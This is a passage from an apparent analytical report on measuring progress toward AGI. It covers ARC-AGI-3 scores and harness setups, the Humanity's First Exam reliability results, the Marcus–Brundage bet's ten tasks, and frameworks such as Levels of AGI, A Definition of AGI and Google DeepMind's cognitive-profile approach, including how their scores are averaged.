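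Continual learning was the only component on which both models scored zero. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed after training. It can use a great deal of text within one session but doesn't retain that text for the next. Khoja and Hiscott thought that solving this would take a breakthrough, though probably only a standard one, because the heads of the leading companies were discussing the problem and had ideas for solving it. That is weak evidence, since companies also invest in problems that stay unsolved for decades. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a model would score above 95% on the whole definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

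### ARC-AGI-3 and learning something new

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, makes benchmarks that are directly relevant to generalisation, planning and efficient learning. It defines AGI as a system that could learn any skill people can, just as efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes the newest version, which consists of 135 small games designed by the foundation's own studio. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to work everything out by trying things. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private to stop developers from training on them.

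Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI took, the score for that level is:

level score = (h/a)²

Each level is scored by dividing the number of actions people need by the number the AI needs, then squaring the result. If people need 10 actions and an AI needs 100, it gets 1%. A system that finished every level with five times as many actions as people would score only 4%, so a score near zero doesn't mean that a model solved nothing. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops a very efficient level from making up for an unfinished one.

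The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people collectively. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept those that at least two of them finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores have since risen, mostly between July and November. The table combines scores from the technical report with those in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives the standard scores for the two November models in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart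 But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what a model keeps between moves. In July, OpenAI found that the official setup threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a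 common setup without company-specific features keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize has published both kinds of score since September.

Comparisons across the two columns can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, TNW included, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain for two months. The ranking also depends on the setup, since Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard one but loses to it on the adapted one.

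In the standard setup, a model must decide what to write down for later, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to do. But people who play the games don't forget their thoughts after every move, so the adapted setup is arguably closer to the conditions of the human test. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 30 points lower on the standard setup, probably more because it takes poor notes than because it can't learn the games.

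These results refute the claim that language models have made no progress on the six problems. GPT-6 Astra learned private games it had not seen and planned sequences of moves in a shorthand it invented as it played. On the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize openly acknowledges that it had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

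The evidence on data efficiency is mixed. GPT-6 Astra needs little experience of a new game, but only after training on a vast amount of data. The games provide no evidence about learning from video. They also don't settle whether models can learn continually, because both setups test memory within a single game and not whether a model could use what it learned a month later.

ARC Prize warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning when GPT-6 Astra came close to one. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Gary Marcus agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the result impressive and was pleased that the model built symbolic models of the games, an approach he has long argued for. But he thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Users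 reported faults within a day of GPT-6.2 Astra's release, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

### Humanity's First Exam and getting easy things right

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests reliability and vision with questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. At least one of five models had to get each question wrong at least once in four attempts, and it had to seem absurd for an advanced AI to fail the question. Four people then tried each question with only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and at least three had to get it right. After further checks, 136 questions remained. Each already had three close variants, which gives 544 prompts in families of four.

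Eighteen models answered every prompt six times. The usual measure is the share of single attempts that are right, and the best five models scored 96% to 98%. Kelly and colleagues were more interested in consistency. If a model gets a prompt right c times out of six, the chance that four of its answers drawn at random are all correct is:

consistency = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. A prompt with all six answers right gets 100%, but one with five right gets C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. The family's score is the product of the figures for its four prompts, so a single wrong answer among the 24 cuts it from 100% to 33%. The best five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%. The measure magnifies small differences, so Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points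 behind on consistency.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability; their main problem is using it inconsistently. The evidence is mainly that the top models solved essentially every family at least once. This standard is generous, since one right answer out of 16, on any of the four variants, is enough. By the paper's own analysis, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six attempts. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and did fairly well on the other three. It is hard to say whether a model that can count the objects in three pictures but never in the fourth has the ability to count.

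Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. More reasoning hardly helped with vision. When the researchers turned down the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision. Unlike the models, people found the visual questions easiest. These results fit Khoja and Hiscott's view that perception is the bottleneck.

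The 73% comes from questions selected because models fail them, and 58% of the prompts include an image, so the figure does not estimate how often vision causes errors in everyday use. An AI model also sorted the errors by cause, although a second model produced nearly the same share.

The human comparison is weaker than the exam's name suggests. On the questions the researchers kept, one person's answer was right 90.8% of the time, below the single-attempt scores of the best models. Nobody measured how consistent people are. Someone who made mistakes at random on 9.2% of attempts would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real people don't make mistakes at random and would surely do better, but the exam can't show that models are less reliable than people.

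Other visual tests from late 2026 give mixed results. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 items, including 16% that none of the eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra got right in any run. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) studied 8,573 failures on tasks of intuitive visual reasoning and attributed 53% to perception, only 5% to abstract reasoning, and about 41% to failing to infer something that the picture doesn't show directly. But in *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, GPT-6 Astra got 94.2% of questions about relative position right and people got 87.2%. Its lead was larger on questions that involved estimating distances, though people and models answered different subsets of the questions. "Vision" is too broad for a single item on a list, because models beat people at some kinds of visual judgement but still make mistakes at others, such as counting keys on a ring.

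### The ten tasks of the Marcus–Brundage bet

A list of tasks avoids some of these difficulties, because a judge can look at the result without deciding which ability produced it. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024) records a bet between Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

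A panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide the bet. Ten completely separate systems can't be used, although some tailoring to each task is allowed. The resources used must be modest, around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

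On 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. The judges do not have to rule until after the deadline, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation of the evidence so far.

| Task | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists, its characters' motives and when to laugh | Open. Models still misidentify people and miss decisive cues in visual tests. |
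| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably close. Khoja and Hiscott already rated models' working memory for text at human level or above in 2025. |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Open. Writing well is no longer the obstacle, but invented facts are. |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Close for turn-based games, less clear for fast or realistic ones. |
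| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open, though a program could check each citation against a database. |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Open. A work-week time horizon at 50% success is far from "reliably". |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement | Open, with little evidence either way. |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | Open, with little evidence either way. |
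| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement | Disputed. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics. |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Closest to done. |

Commercial video games provide evidence besides ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI lists several that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten, and the model also completed a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. These puzzle, card and role-playing games give players plenty of time to think, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would do at "almost any" game.

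Progress has been greatest on proofs. Mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that other experts can fill in. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language exact enough for a program to check every step. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of AI agents did the work in 11 days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification catalogues the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* reports that the work took dozens of agents 24 days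 and exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

Either project is far harder than formalising a typical paper, but Anthropic and Axiom Math each chose their own theorem, and Axiom's staff directed its agents. The bet is about arbitrary proofs. To pass the agreed test, an AI must formalise all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results already in formal libraries or results that need a limited amount of extra reading. An AI that can formalise 15,000 pages will probably pass this test when someone runs it, so the task is best described as unconfirmed.

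The result of the scientific discovery task depends much more on how the judges interpret it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Few human mathematicians ever achieve anything comparable. Yet the bet calls for a "scientific" discovery that shifts a paradigm, and a judge could say that a proof of what most experts already believed is neither scientific nor paradigm-shifting.

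Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks. Four tasks match what ordinary adults can do, two match experts, and the last four match the best people in the world. Even if AI manages the first six, he needs two of the last four. Formalising proofs is likely to be one, so he needs at least one more from books, screenplays and discoveries. If AI fails at either film comprehension or bug-free code, he needs two of those three. In early 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). Mathematical results since then have helped Brundage, but he needs so many of the tasks that Marcus is still the favourite.

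Eight successes on the bet's ten tasks would be good evidence of generality, but fewer than eight wouldn't show that AGI had failed to arrive. One reader commented that hardly any humans can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so those tasks demand more than AGI. The objection is sound for any definition that only requires AI to match people at most cognitive tasks. Under such a definition, a system that equalled an ordinary professional at almost everything could be AGI even if it failed four of the ten tasks.

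### Moving the goalposts

People who expect AGI soon often complain that sceptics replace each item on their lists as soon as AI solves it. Plenty of evidence supports this complaint. The post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* cited that score as part of a case against very near-term AGI, arguing that AI was failing at problems people find easy and improving on them slowly. GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8% on the same benchmark. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the ARC series, describes each version as a response to limitations that progress on the previous one had revealed. ARC Prize itself calls the gap between AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target".

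Some tests are designed so that current AI scores poorly. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, excluded any question that leading models could answer. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% when the exam was released in early 2025. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that "the low scores were the point." By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Kelly and colleagues used a similar filter for their easy questions. A low first score on such a test mainly shows that the filter worked, so how fast the score rises afterwards is more informative.

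Sceptics reply that a model can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. ARC Prize has evidence from its earlier benchmarks, which represent colours as numbers. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned the benchmark. ARC Prize took this as a strong sign that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, leaving it little to work out during the test. Scaffolds can also make test scores misleading. One hand-built scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game but left it at 0% on another.

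If a test has leaked or a developer has trained for it, replacing it with a new test of the same ability doesn't move the goalposts. ARC-AGI-3 is mostly such a replacement, since it keeps Chollet's 2019 idea of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, although it adds exploration and goal-setting. This defence is much weaker when nobody can identify a leak or a related task that the model fails. After GPT-6 Astra's results on private games, sceptics have the burden of showing where its ability to learn fails, and "open-ended tasks in the real world" is still too vague an answer to test.

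Adding abilities that most people lack is harder to defend. ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and self-improving AI as subjects for its next benchmarks. Kelly and colleagues expect the reliability floor to rise until it includes math and programming problems that humans find difficult. These are useful to measure, but failing at them wouldn't show that AI falls short of human ability. A list that grows this way would never be empty, even for a system far beyond AGI.

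AGI Society notes that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and when prominent executives said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, they didn't name one. One way to limit the argument is to fix the tasks, threshold, deadline and method of judging before anyone knows the results, as Marcus and Brundage did in their bet. They later reworded the task on proofs, but they published the change, and it made the task easier for AI.

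## Dividing general intelligence into components and levels

A list of missing abilities may leave something out, so some researchers instead divide general intelligence into pillars meant to cover all of it. The result depends heavily on which pillars they choose and how they combine the grades. With the same test results, one rule for combining grades puts GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, while another puts it at zero.

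### Levels of performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, was the first widely used framework of this kind. It is a grid whose rows grade a system's performance against people's. Its two columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

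| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
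| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

From level 2 upwards, the scale compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at level 2 but were at level 1 on most tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI".

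The grid helps sort out arguments in which people use "AGI" to mean different things. Two researchers who said in 2023 that language models already were AGI meant level 1. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, helped popularise a definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which fits level 2. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4.

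However, they left the general column unfinished. They did not specify which tasks count, what share of them a system must master, or whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, are compulsory. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. A very uneven system's level depends almost entirely on this share. For example, a system might beat every human at 60% of cognitive tasks and be no better than an unskilled person at the other 40%. It would be a superintelligence if "most" means more than half, but Emerging AGI, four rows lower, if "most" means 90%.

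The levels also describe what a system can do at its best, which may be more than its users get from it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people. They thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users could not write prompts that brought out its best work.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, took issue with the columns. They argued that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting an AI agent's impact requires knowing how general it is. Above a null level for systems that can't do anything, they proposed five levels:

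| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in every domain |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo, which only plays Go, at G.1. Its successor AlphaZero fits G.2 because it also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi, but both are in the narrow column of the older grid. The distinction between G.3 and G.4 is more important, because most arguments about whether AGI has arrived concern systems between the two. Google DeepMind's definition, which requires AI to match people at "most cognitive tasks", corresponds roughly to G.4.

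The finer scale is still vague, since a system that covers 51% of domains and one that covers 99% are both at G.4. Unlike the older grid, the five levels don't specify how good the agent has to be compared with people. Counting domains also requires a list of them, and what makes up a majority will depend on whether the list treats mathematics as one domain or ten.

### The ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*

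*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from psychology. It defines an AGI as an AI that has at least the range of mental abilities that a well-educated adult has, and is at least as good at using them. The paper's 33 authors include Khoja and Marcus, who agreed on this definition although they disagree about how soon AGI will come.

The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. Psychologists give many tests to many people and look at which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at one kind of spatial puzzle tend to be good at another, but are less reliably good at vocabulary, the two puzzles probably draw on a common ability. Factor analysis is the statistical method for finding these groups of related tests, and CHC theory summarises more than a century of its results. The theory puts general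 intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Since around 2000, nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one person at a time have followed it, explicitly or implicitly.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains. Each domain is worth 10 percentage points, divided among narrower abilities, and a total of 100% means AGI. The table gives the scores for each domain out of ten.

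| Domain | Examples of the tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense, science, history, popular culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document; correct typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback; plan a trip | 0 | 7 |
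| Working memory | Reorder a list of numbers; answer questions about a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot what is odd in a picture; fold a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; say which note is higher | 0 | 6 |
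| Speed | Read, calculate, react and move a pointer quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, and some later work uses that figure.

Both models have a *jagged profile*, with high scores in some domains and very low ones in others. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories. The gains between models were also uneven. Of the 30 points separating them, 19 came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and none from speed or either kind of long-term memory. In memory retrieval, both models scored four of the six points for producing ideas fluently and none of the four for avoiding made-up facts.

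Developers can work around some of these gaps. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model's context so the model seems to remember the project, and a search tool can supply facts the model would otherwise get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Long contexts take a lot of computation, and they don't scale to work that builds up over days or weeks. But a user who gets a correct answer may not care whether the model remembered it or looked it up.

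The definition is a set of task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two careful graders may give different totals. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from simply having a college degree, so many graduates would presumably score lower.

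In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the newest models have no official scores. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that it would gain points for reasoning, in particular for inferring unstated rules. The year's mathematical proofs would not raise scores, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and the scale stops at the level of an educated adult. A model that still stored no new memories could not score above 90%. Khoja's forecast of a score above 95% would require more than half of the marks for memory storage, even from a model that was perfect at everything else.

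### How to combine the ten scores

The total is an ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of the ten domains. It lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is much less forgiving:

arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

A system that scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90% but a geometric mean of zero, because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together. Hendrycks and colleagues use nearly the same example to warn against relying on their own total. They write that a system that scored 90% but could not store memories would have a kind of amnesia, so evaluators should publish the whole profile of scores. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, although their total lets high scores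 in some domains offset a low score in another.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rescored the same results with a formula that covers both means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The number p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, M is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean. When p is −1, M is the harmonic mean, which penalizes weaknesses even more, and as p becomes very negative, M approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati's own measure is the average of M over all values of p from −1 to 1.

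| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average over p | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. It comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with 0.000001 to keep the formula from breaking down. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have multiplied the mean by (1/1000)^(1/10), or about a half, and GPT-5 would have scored 8%. GPT-4's mean still rounds to zero because it had four zeros. The average over p depends much less on the replacement value. With the latest domain scores and a true zero, GPT-5's average is about 22%, close to the published 24%. On the same basis, the system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get about 36%.

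Both simple rules handle scores near zero badly. If GPT-5 had earned 1% of the marks for memory storage instead of none, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 57.1% and its geometric mean from zero to 39%. Fourati simulated a hypothetical successor that earned 30%, which would bring the means to 60% and 54%. Amnesia therefore lowers the arithmetic mean too little, and a trace of memory raises the geometric mean too much. Since people grade these tests by hand and round to whole points, the difference between 0% and 1% deserves little weight.

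Fourati argues that the lower figures are more realistic because they are close to results on hard benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a difficult reasoning test. This is weak support, because percentages on different scales have no fixed relation to each other. The same reasoning would also imply that GPT-6.2 Astra is almost an AGI, since its score on ARC-AGI-2 is near-perfect.

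The better argument for a strict rule is that abilities depend on one another. A person with poor working memory has trouble reasoning, however good their logic is. Whether the same is true of a machine depends on how well workarounds replace the missing ability, which no averaging formula can determine.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoid the problem of averaging by not calculating a total. Their framework, which Google DeepMind released in March 2026, also divides cognition into ten parts, but the parts are different. Eight are basic faculties:

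- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

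They criticize earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. In their procedure, evaluators first test a system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, evaluators calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each faculty. These ten percentages make up the system's *cognitive profile*.

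Burnell and colleagues interpret a profile mainly by its lowest score. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further checks because a sample may not include the most able people.

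Burnell and colleagues say that a system meeting the middle standard matches at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty taken separately, but most people would still do better on at least one faculty than a system exactly at the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would be below the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be much higher, but still well under half. By the same calculation, few people would be above the median on all ten, so a system that passed would be more evenly able than most humans.

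Evaluators would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users never interact with the model alone. Burnell and colleagues admit that this has awkward results. Crediting a system for its tools is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, and a test of historical knowledge doesn't measure that knowledge if the system can search the internet. The dispute over setups for ARC-AGI-3 raised the same problem.

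The paper shows profiles for three imaginary systems but no real ones. Good tests didn't exist for much of the framework, and many existing tests were public.

### Tests from the public contest

To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind held a contest with Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in a blog post with the same title as the paper. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 each for the top two entries on every faculty and $25,000 each for the four best overall.

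*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, a prize-winning entry on executive functions made up of simple games in which conditions change partway through. In one set, the player gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. When the goal changes, a good player may have to abandon the farm. In one game, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku wrote that building had been a critical mistake, but carried on in order to finish what it had started. In the other set, the player must discover which creatures beat which. One model found a winning match on its third turn, then wasted turns confirming that the alternatives were worse.

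Another entry, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), tests planning by asking models to schedule employees' shifts. A conventional program can calculate the best possible schedule, so a model gets a score from 0 to 100 instead of pass or fail. Models averaged 81.5 on the small problems, 58.3 on the medium ones and 28.6 on the large ones, which have up to 3,360 slots.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
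|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked last of these four on the small and medium problems but second on the large ones. The ranking depends on problem difficulty even within a single part of one faculty, which a single score for executive functions would not show.

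Neither test has the large human sample that the framework requires. Five people tried Turn Bench and found it easy, which shows that the models' mistakes are strange, but five people are too few to calculate a percentile. The scheduling test scores models against a perfect solution. Few people could fill thousands of slots well by hand, so a model that scores 50 might be far above the human median.

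Turn Bench's designer acknowledged that a low score might mean the prompt failed to bring out a model's best play, and that there was no evidence that success at the games carries over to useful work. The judging also drew complaints. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, some in the Kaggle community called one of the grand-prize entries "blatant AI slop". Even if AI did write the entry, the test could still work well.

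### Whether human abilities are the right categories for machines

Both sets of ten come from research on people, and there are reasons to doubt that machine ability divides along the same lines. CHC theory describes differences between people. If everyone in a sample does a task equally well, the scores don't vary, so factor analysis can't identify the ability behind it. The theory can therefore omit an important ability that nearly all adults share, and machines may lack exactly such abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues did include tasks that hardly any adult would fail, such as counting the people in a picture, but a theory of human differences can't be used to decide how much those tasks should count.

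A second problem is that a test score may not imply the same abilities in a model as in a person. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly count the mugs in a photograph, because human abilities tend to go together and everyone learns the basics first. A short test of a person is therefore evidence of many abilities it doesn't cover. The same inference is unsafe for a model, which may have practised on thousands of similar questions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. In 2023, Morris and colleagues warned that many psychological tests might not be valid for computers and said researchers should check them first.

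Some evidence suggests that machine abilities are correlated too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found that many capabilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in pretraining. The Epoch Capabilities Index also would not work if models' results on different benchmarks were unrelated. But this may only mean that bigger models are better at most things. It doesn't show that memory, reasoning and perception are separate parts of a model, as they seem to be in people, or that ten is the right number of parts.

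The two frameworks divide intelligence differently. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, counts speed as one of ten equal domains. The Google DeepMind framework, by Burnell and colleagues, measures speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Planning is worth one point out of 100 in the first framework but is a main component of one of the ten faculties in the second. Metacognition is a full faculty in the second but has no domain of its own in the first. A large improvement in a model's planning could therefore appear as real progress on the second profile and almost none on the first.

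Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that CHC theory is the best-tested account of it. They add that testing abilities separately exposes weaknesses that a system's strengths can mask on broader tasks. Burnell and colleagues make a more modest case, calling their framework a starting point. They use its categories to describe what a system can do, without assuming anything about how it does it. They think some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out to be irrelevant to machines, and they note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving the world through laser scanners.

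The reply is convincing if the question is whether AI can do what people can do, because a checklist for that has to come from human abilities, even if the machine works in a completely different way. It is less convincing when researchers use the profile to identify what is holding a system back. A low score for memory storage may not limit a machine the way amnesia limits a person, because long contexts, notes and search tools may be good substitutes in some jobs, though useless in others.

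Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks. One way would be to grade many models on all ten parts and test whether a model's profile is better than a single overall score at predicting which jobs the model fails at. *A Definition of AGI* gives profiles for two models and Google DeepMind's paper gives none, which is far too few for this test.

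## Who decides that AGI has been reached

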